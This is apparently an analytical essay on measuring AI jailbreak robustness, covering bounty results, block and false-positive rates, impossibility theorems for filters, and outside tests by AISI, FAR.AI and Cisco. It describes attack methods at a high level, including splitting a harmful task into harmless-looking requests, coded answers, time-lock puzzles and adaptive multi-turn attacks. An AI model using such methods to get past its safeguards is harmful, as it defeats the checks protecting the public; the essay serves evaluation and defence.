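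Some differences work in the other direction. A real attacker risks losing their account, while a bounty participant has permission to keep going. Developers also fix the weaknesses they find, and Anthropic promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. But these points mostly concern how long a jailbreak would stay useful, and I don't expect them to cancel out the four differences above.

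### What counts as a break

The 11 candidate breaks in the table show how much a count can depend on the definition of a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 breaks of Fable 5.1 across four tasks. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts.

It set one session aside because the testers had only found and patched a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, they had divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never gave Fable 5.1 the overall objective. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

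The number of breaks is 11 by the testers' own judgement, 10 without the permitted case, 4 if a break requires a working exploit, and 0 if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic's reading is reasonable for judging the classifiers, since they blocked requests that stated the objective. It is less satisfactory for judging risk, because a real attacker can also use a second model. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the four sessions gave the attacker little uplift, but the card includes no test of this.

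### From one attempt to many

Block rates also mean little until they are converted into the chance that repeated attempts succeed. If a safeguard blocks 99% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 63% for 100 attempts, as in the earlier example of layered safeguards, and 95% for 300. At the public bounty's pace of 36 seconds per attempt, 300 attempts take three hours. The example is realistic, because Anthropic gave the same 99% figure for the classifier it added after a report from Amazon in June 2026.

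Attempts are usually not independent here either, and whether the formula overstates or understates the risk depends on the attacker. Suppose a safeguard always misses the same 1% of requests and always blocks the other 99%. Someone whose request is in the blocked group can repeat it 300 times and fail every time. The formula therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying minor variations on one idea.

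The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each block, because the tenth attempt has a better chance than the first. It also covers only the first success. Someone who finds a reusable jailbreak can keep using it until the developer notices, and can pass it to others, so later attempts may succeed almost every time. The 99% block rate also depends on which attacks the developer included. If those were mostly known techniques, the rate against a new one may be much lower.

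One of OpenAI's tests avoids the assumption by measuring the effect of repeated attempts directly. Automated attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. Given a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them, so the result reflects any tendency of failures to cluster. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training. The result still depends on how good the automated attackers are, and it covers the model without its production safeguards.

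### What safeguards block by mistake

A developer could reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking every request. Any figure for missed attacks therefore needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and a developer widens the safety margin by lowering the score at which blocking starts. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of testing in the Constitutional Classifiers study refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's reworked version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It also raised running costs by about a quarter.

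Its successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses less compute because a small first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Fable 5 uses the same two-stage design.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback to Opus 4.8. Fewer than one session in 20 therefore had a fallback, but this isn't a false-positive rate, since some of those fallbacks were presumably correct. Suppose that 4% of a million sessions trigger a fallback and that one session in 1,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, 39,000 of the 40,000 sessions with a fallback are harmless. The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. A security engineer or biologist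 may trigger a fallback every day, while somebody who uses Fable 5 to write letters may never trigger one.

The June card contains a much lower number that is easy to mistake for the same thing. Fable 5 declined to engage with 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts across 16 policy areas through the programming interface, and 0.49% on Anthropic's own website. This measure probably does not count questions that Opus 4.8 answered instead, although those users did not get the model they were paying for.

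Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing. This measures whether the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking, and is little evidence of how well they catch attackers who hide what they are doing. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done a good deal of work before it was blocked.

Fable 5.1 appears to have avoided the trade-off between robustness and false positives, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and comparable robustness. Better classifiers can produce this result, but Anthropic also changed its policy. It now lets every user look for flaws in source code, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs. When a developer permits something it used to block, users are blocked less often and testers have fewer ways to succeed, even if the classifier is no more accurate. For example,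 Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code files, and Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its current policy allows it. The change may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws in their own code, but it makes the two models' figures harder to compare.

OpenAI similarly claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which its short safety overview calls a "Pareto improvement". Two days earlier, it had warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity. The claims are compatible because OpenAI ran its safe-response evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, whereas customers use it with the classifiers and monitors that cause much of the disruption.

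### Results with and without safeguards

How much a missed attack matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore recommends that companies report two sets of results. Tests before mitigation measure the model's dangerous abilities without safeguards, which is roughly what an attacker would get from a complete jailbreak or from stealing the model. Tests after mitigation measure whether the safeguards withstand attacks.

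The proposal dates from the time of OpenAI's o1, and its survey of companies describes past practice. OpenAI reported results from before and after mitigation for o1, Anthropic reported only abilities before mitigation for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only results after mitigation.

A small demonstration in the proposal shows why one kind of measurement is not enough. The researchers tested four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as realistic harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered less than a failure of o1's. Either measure alone would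 have grouped two different models together. The researchers chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily and did not present the exercise as a safety evaluation.

The 2026 cards come closer to the proposal, in different ways. Anthropic tests hacking ability on Mythos 5 with safeguards off, and robustness on Fable 5 or a stand-in with safeguards on. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra cover the model's own refusals. Fable 5's 5% is the share of tasks completed against the whole system, while Astra's 8.5% is the share of requests that one layer failed to refuse, so these figures don't show that the two are about equally hard to break.

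Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much capability its safeguards block. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's normal defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fire consistently and the user gets Opus 4.8's answer. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers fire, and a jailbreak that fully restored the model's abilities would raise the success rate on this test from 8.8% to 88.4%.

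Without safeguards, the figure for Mythos 5.1 rose to 98.0%, and flagged requests to Fable 5.1 still fall back to Opus 4.8. So although Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5, a successful attacker would gain somewhat more. The robustness result alone would not have shown this increase.

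## Theoretical arguments that no safeguard can be complete

A test can show whether anyone broke a safeguard in the time available, but not that nobody ever will. So when developers write that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, they are going beyond their test results. Their claim could be a theorem, a generalisation from the many defences that have already failed, or a forecast about future attackers. A theorem would hold for every future model, whereas a better defence could overturn the other two.

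Several theorems each show that one kind of safeguard must fail under certain assumptions, but none covers all the layers of safeguards around a model such as Fable 5. The developers' claim that no model is fully jailbreak-proof is therefore mostly a generalisation and a forecast, though the theorems make it more plausible.

### Behaviour that training makes rarer

Refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether "unlikely" is enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

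P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the share of the ill-behaved source, P₋, in the model before anyone enters a prompt. Training reduces α, but if it stays above zero and the two sources differ enough, some prompt provably makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

The proof depends on how a prompt changes the weights of the two sources. A language model predicts the next words from the earlier ones, so each sentence of a prompt works like evidence about which source is producing the text. A sentence typical of the ill-behaved source, P₋, multiplies that source's odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. The odds start near α, so the two sources become equally likely after about log(1/α) ÷ β such sentences. The full bound on the prompt's length is (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), where ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and that of P₋.

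The length of the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour grows only with the logarithm of how rare that behaviour is, so even very effective training lengthens it little. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's LLaMA models. At β = 10, training that made the bad behaviour a million times rarer would lengthen the necessary prompt by only about 1.4 sentences (ln 1,000,000 / 10 ≈ 1.4).

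The theorem applies to real models only if they resemble such a mixture. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They tested traits such as agreeableness, not help with weapons or hacking. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also covers only the model itself. Its proof uses prompts made of text typical of the bad behaviour, and a classifier reading those prompts would have a good chance of catching them. The result therefore supports adding a second layer of protection and doesn't show that this layer will fail.

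### Judging an output by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues examined that second layer in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Their first argument, about filters that judge a program by what it would do, relies on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do).

A program that runs another program and then deletes the user's files will delete them only if the other program finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

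Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real models, because computers have limited memory and models produce answers of limited length. Their second argument does cover such answers. Suppose the bookseller's customer and the chatbot agree that "good morning" means the butler did it and "good evening" means he didn't. A filter that checks only the answer would detect only a greeting. If the model can follow any such code and the user might know any code, every possible answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must also stop disguised answers would therefore have to block everything or nothing.

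This works because the filter has no access to the agreement. A filter that also checks the customer's question might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem covers only output filtering, but add that a user can write the instructions as a program, which brings back the difficulty of predicting what programs do.

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies however accurate the filter is, because a harmful task can consist of parts that are each harmless. Similarly, a customer who wants to know the murderer in a mystery novel can ask who had a key to the library, who was left-handed and who lied about the train, each in a separate conversation. The testers who worked on Fable 5.1 divided their requests in much this way. The attacker must know how to put the parts together, which limits how much a novice gains. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat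 this as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies more exactly when a perfect filter is impossible. For a model that can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. One direction is immediate, since a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because a finite number of errors could be fixed with a list of corrections.

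A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. If it misjudged only one text of each length, for example, its users might never encounter an error. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not establish a minimum above zero for the average error rate.

Amer and colleagues also describe cases where perfect enforcement is possible. It may be impossible to determine from a program's text whether it will ever send money, but a monitor that checks every transfer before it happens can stop them all. This helps limit what AI agents do. It helps much less when the harm lies in what the user learns from an answer, because there is no later action for the developer to intercept. For policies defined by meaning or effect, they recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

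### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has to use less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how this can be a weakness. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that reading it takes a certain amount of computing time, however clever the reader is. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that otherwise looks innocent, so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not. If time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

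The theorem states only that this happens for some models. Ball and colleagues built their model for the purpose and concede that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have later turned out to be real, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform in which a flaw once considered theoretical cost over $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that today's commercial models can be attacked in this way.

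Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model, if the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise, as it might be in a complex business plan. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. Fable 5 has such filters, but the theorem does not cover Anthropic's probes, because they read the model's internal activity.

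Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a narrower safeguard, which rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They prove that the rewriting cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output strictly safe.

As a safe prompt gradually changes into an unsafe one, it reaches a border where it is no longer strictly safe. A safeguard that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must, by continuity, also leave the prompt at that border unchanged. The basic theorem therefore proves only a borderline failure. To prove that some outputs are clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises beyond the border.

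A computer checked the proofs, which removes most doubts about the logic but cannot show that the assumptions fit a real product. The paper's own list of exceptions includes refusal training, output filters, human review and classifiers that simply block a prompt, which together cover most of what protects Fable 5.

### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. The paper proves something much weaker than what NIST claimed, which is that some prompt can get past any set of rules given to an AI system. The press repeated that claim, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

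The preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. (*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.) The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that prints the text *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so they print only finitely many texts. The statement is true of all other texts, including infinitely many forbidden prompts.
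3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one, and print the prompt.
4. The length of this search program grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. It has then printed a text that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, even though it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But the statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", but the paper does not derive this conclusion.

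The step fails in a simple case. Suppose the bookseller's policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "murderer". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, yet a word search blocks them all. A customer can still ask "who did it?", but that is a weakness in the choice of policy, which the theorem does not address. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail stops them by definition.

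Vassilev's second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. A model that reads a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 10^5,000,000 prompts, and Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all. But that is an argument about resources, and a good filter may not need to examine prompts one by one.

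*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a later attempt to apply Gödel's reasoning to AI, has a similar gap. Its argument applies only to systems that can express statements about what they can derive, and according to its appendix, practical language models probably don't meet this condition.

Vassilev also makes an informal argument, which is better than the proof. Human language is ambiguous, people can express a harmful intention in countless ways, and a fixed set of rules will probably miss some of them. That argument is enough to support NIST's practical advice, which is to red-team constantly, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage when one fails. The announcement contains no company or model names and no proposal to take any model off the market.

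### What happened to twelve published defences

The strongest support for the developers' claim comes from experience. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. They broke most of the 12 with success rates above 90%.

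| Type of defence | Example | Against fixed attacks | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | Not given here | 71% |
| Hidden test the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | Not given here | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

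The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A developer that tests its safeguards only with automated attackers may therefore overestimate them.

None of the 12 defences proved robust. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 22% of such defences being sound (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Most were also single defences, whereas a commercial system has several layers. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters. But when they attacked filters, they gave the automated search each filter's confidence score, which a company need not reveal, and no attacker risked losing an account. The study is very good evidence that published success rates against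 fixed attacks mean little, but weaker evidence that a monitored, layered system will fail in practice.

### From existence to cost

A system can be secure even when a way to break it exists. Trying every key will eventually decrypt a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nasr and colleagues accept that the amount of computation an attack needs can provide security, but they distinguish this from a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. Their study did not measure how hard each defence was to break.

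The theorems also don't establish whether bypassing a model's safeguards gives an attacker useful answers. Elaborate jailbreaks can make a model perform worse, which might protect the public even after the safeguards fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack got past the classifiers on 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

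These tests used multiple-choice science questions. In a preliminary experiment on a longer, multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average. The loss may therefore still matter for complicated attacks, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it in their safety arguments.

Although his conclusion is pessimistic, Vassilev says in the NIST announcement that the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Detection helps by shortening a bypass's useful life. Suppose a bypass costs $50,000 to find and each use earns the attacker $1,000. The attacker needs 50 uses to break even, so a developer that closes the bypass after 20 makes the attack unprofitable without making the bypass any harder to find. The attacker could still profit if the same bypass works on other companies' models. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying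 this often happens soon after hackers find a weakness in one system.

This response to the theorems mostly changes the question from whether a bypass exists to whether an attacker would find it worth the effort. The change is reasonable because the existence of a bypass is weak evidence of how much harm is likely.

Two of the theorems do, however, bear on how much effort an attack takes. In Wolf and colleagues' model, the prompt needed is short, and in Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker needs little computation while the filter needs a lot. A developer who relies on attacks being difficult has to explain why its system doesn't meet the theorems' assumptions, or produce evidence that attacks on it take a lot of effort in practice.

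The reply is also weaker when the attacker doesn't care about money and needs only one success. If a single answer is enough to cause severe harm, closing the bypass afterwards is too late, so the developer has to rely on the bypass being hard to find in the first place.

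## Tests by outside researchers and government institutes

The British institute AISI counts the hours its experts need to break a model, and the research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a bypass in dollars. Both found large differences between developers, which saying that "any model" can be jailbroken does not convey.

### Expert hours at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with the leading companies, with its staff posing as attackers. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems and had found a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

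AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours to find, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That is real progress, but one pair of systems is weak evidence of a trend. AISI did not name the developers, and developers differ a lot at any given time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, said that the team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours for others. Two models released on the same day could therefore differ tenfold, and part of the fortyfold rise may reflect which two systems AISI chose to compare.

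The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject. The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the company had concentrated its defences on biology. A system card can therefore accurately report strong safeguards on one subject while users are already posting forbidden answers on others.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards, and he says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved. Withstanding a practised team for seven hours is therefore more impressive than withstanding a new team for as long. Automation complicates the measure further by replacing expert time with computing time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that generates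 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a company's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money it puts into them. The developers are right that no model is fully jailbreak-proof, but this doesn't explain why one model withstands attacks for 30 minutes and another for five hours.

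The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described these results as "huge strides", but Davies, discussing the same work, said "we're a long way from cracking it". The assessments differ because the government was comparing new safeguards with old ones, while Davies was comparing them with what a dedicated adversary can do.

### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

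The best-documented results from 2026 concern hacking, where legitimate and malicious requests are harder to tell apart than in biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

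The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 before its July launch also worked on long tasks. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card, they supported work such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. Experiments at Anthropic had left open the possibility that jailbreaks make a model much worse at long tasks, but AISI's result suggests that a developer can't count on that.

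OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks that AISI reported. If AISI was among OpenAI's trusted testers with extra access, a real attacker would probably need longer than AISI did to find a jailbreak.

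AISI's partial progress against Fable 5 before launch is harder to interpret. The brief first round of testing ended before AISI succeeded, so it gives only a minimum for the time needed to jailbreak the model. Without knowing how long the round lasted, nobody can say whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.5. The progress does suggest that more time might have been enough.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

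AISI usually withholds the names of the systems it compares. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) published names, counts and costs for flagship models from four American developers in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They did the work for FAR.AI during two separate weeks in June and July 2026.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The team tested them through each company's ordinary programming interface on up to 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each attack on a small sample of requests first and used the full set only for attacks that did well. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than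 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. The expert had not tailored them to any one model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

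FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasises that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. The attack counts support a minimum gap of only about 21-fold. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be up to about one in 333 at the 95% confidence level, and Grok 4.5's rate was one in 16. The estimated costs differ by a factor of about 240, so the rest of the gap comes from other parts of the estimate, probably including the price of querying each model. Attackers have to pay that price too, but a higher price doesn't mean a model has better safeguards. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the figures but not the ranking.

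The counts are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. When the team checked the graders against human labels on 600 attempts, they wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. In biology they missed 33% of the successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The graders may do better on full, detailed answers than on patchy ones, and they recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11.4% of the successes.

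A test that finds no jailbreaks doesn't prove that a model is unbreakable. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but writes that its result is "not a certificate of safety". Only days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model in every round of testing. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers, including the automated one that AISI published in February.

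The developers' history with FAR.AI may also have helped them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that the organisation found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and worked with both companies to mitigate them. Their later models may therefore be better prepared for the kind of attack FAR.AI uses than for others. This is a reason for caution about the ranking, although such testing is also meant to help developers fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

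A separate test by Cisco, a networking and security company, had broadly similar results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations. When attackers could continue after a refusal, they succeeded 11–16% of the time against Anthropic's models, nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, at 88% with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on roughly halved the rate, so one setting can matter as much as the choice of developer.

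In Cisco's tests, models' rankings also depended heavily on the kind of attack. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of any model in conversations, at about 8%. GPT-5.4's failure rate was about nine times as high in conversations as on single prompts. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores would have underestimated the risk from GPT-5.4 and ranked Nova 2 Lite too low.

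### Does the gap matter more than the shared flaw?

Wired asked two academics about FAR.AI's results, and both focused on the differences between companies. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, said some companies clearly know how to defend against at least these attacks and asked why others don't use the same defences. Stephen Casper of Harvard predicted that if a major misuse incident happens soon, it will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

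On this reading, the admission that every model can be jailbroken is true but distracts from a problem that companies could fix now. Perfect resistance may be out of reach, but that doesn't excuse a company whose model can be jailbroken for $58. AISI's finding about effort and money supports this reading, as does FAR.AI's choice of attacks that other developers already block with publicly described methods.

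Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told Wired that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. His point about severity is fair. FAR.AI's human labellers, who were not subject experts, checked that an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but did not assess the accuracy themselves. Some answers counted as successful jailbreaks may therefore have been wrong or no better than a web search. His point about comprehensiveness helps Google much less, since testing a wider set of attacks could only have revealed more ways to jailbreak Gemini.

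How much the gap matters also depends on what the less well-defended models can do. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, so Anthropic's safeguards do little to protect the public when both models can do the task. They matter most for tasks that only the best-defended models can perform. AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give defenders time to prepare before other developers reach the same abilities at lower cost.

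### From the cost of a break to the number of attackers

A successful test proves that a bypass exists and shows roughly how much effort those testers needed to find it. It doesn't establish how often real attackers succeed. AISI has broken every system it tried, but its record would be the same whether one malicious user in a million gets through or one in two. Estimating that share would require knowing how many people try, how skilled they are and when they give up. The companies are best placed to find out because they have the data on how people use their systems.

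The dollar figures have the same limitation. FAR.AI explains that they measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, not what anyone would pay for one. Its researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts. A criminal who did that might lose several accounts along the way, which would raise the cost. Sharing a jailbreak would lower the cost per person. If one costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people split the cost, each pays $14, and the strongest models become cheaper to break than Grok 4.5 until the developer notices.

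Claims on social media usually come with even less information. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who had claimed to bypass Fable 5 a month earlier, claimed to have a technique that works on all models. This should be treated as unverified until someone else reproduces it on named models with a stated set of requests. FAR.AI's results neither confirm nor refute it, because a new technique might not be among the 67 that FAR.AI used. The choice of requests matters most because jailbreaking the same model can take 10 minutes on one subject and five hours on another. A technique could therefore work on every model but obtain only answers that no developer had tried hard to protect.

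### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published its most detailed jailbreak results about a Chinese company, DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

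Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, had already reported a similar result that February. CAISI added a comparison and an official interpretation. It wrote that DeepSeek's security shortcomings may pose a risk to US national security, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

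TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models on its own machines instead of using the vendors' services. It can't have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are not public. CAISI presumably reached those models through their developers, perhaps with extra filters in place, while DeepSeek's models would have had only their own refusal training to protect them. The test is still realistic, because an attacker can also download DeepSeek's models and run them without filters. But the difference in results may be due more to DeepSeek's models being open than to their being Chinese.

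Later evidence is consistent with that. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro notes that developers cannot patch copies of an open model after release, so a bypass keeps working indefinitely. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of that model to write many of the harmful requests for their study. American open models can also be vulnerable. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, attackers succeeded most often against an open Nvidia model, compromising it 94.3% of the time.

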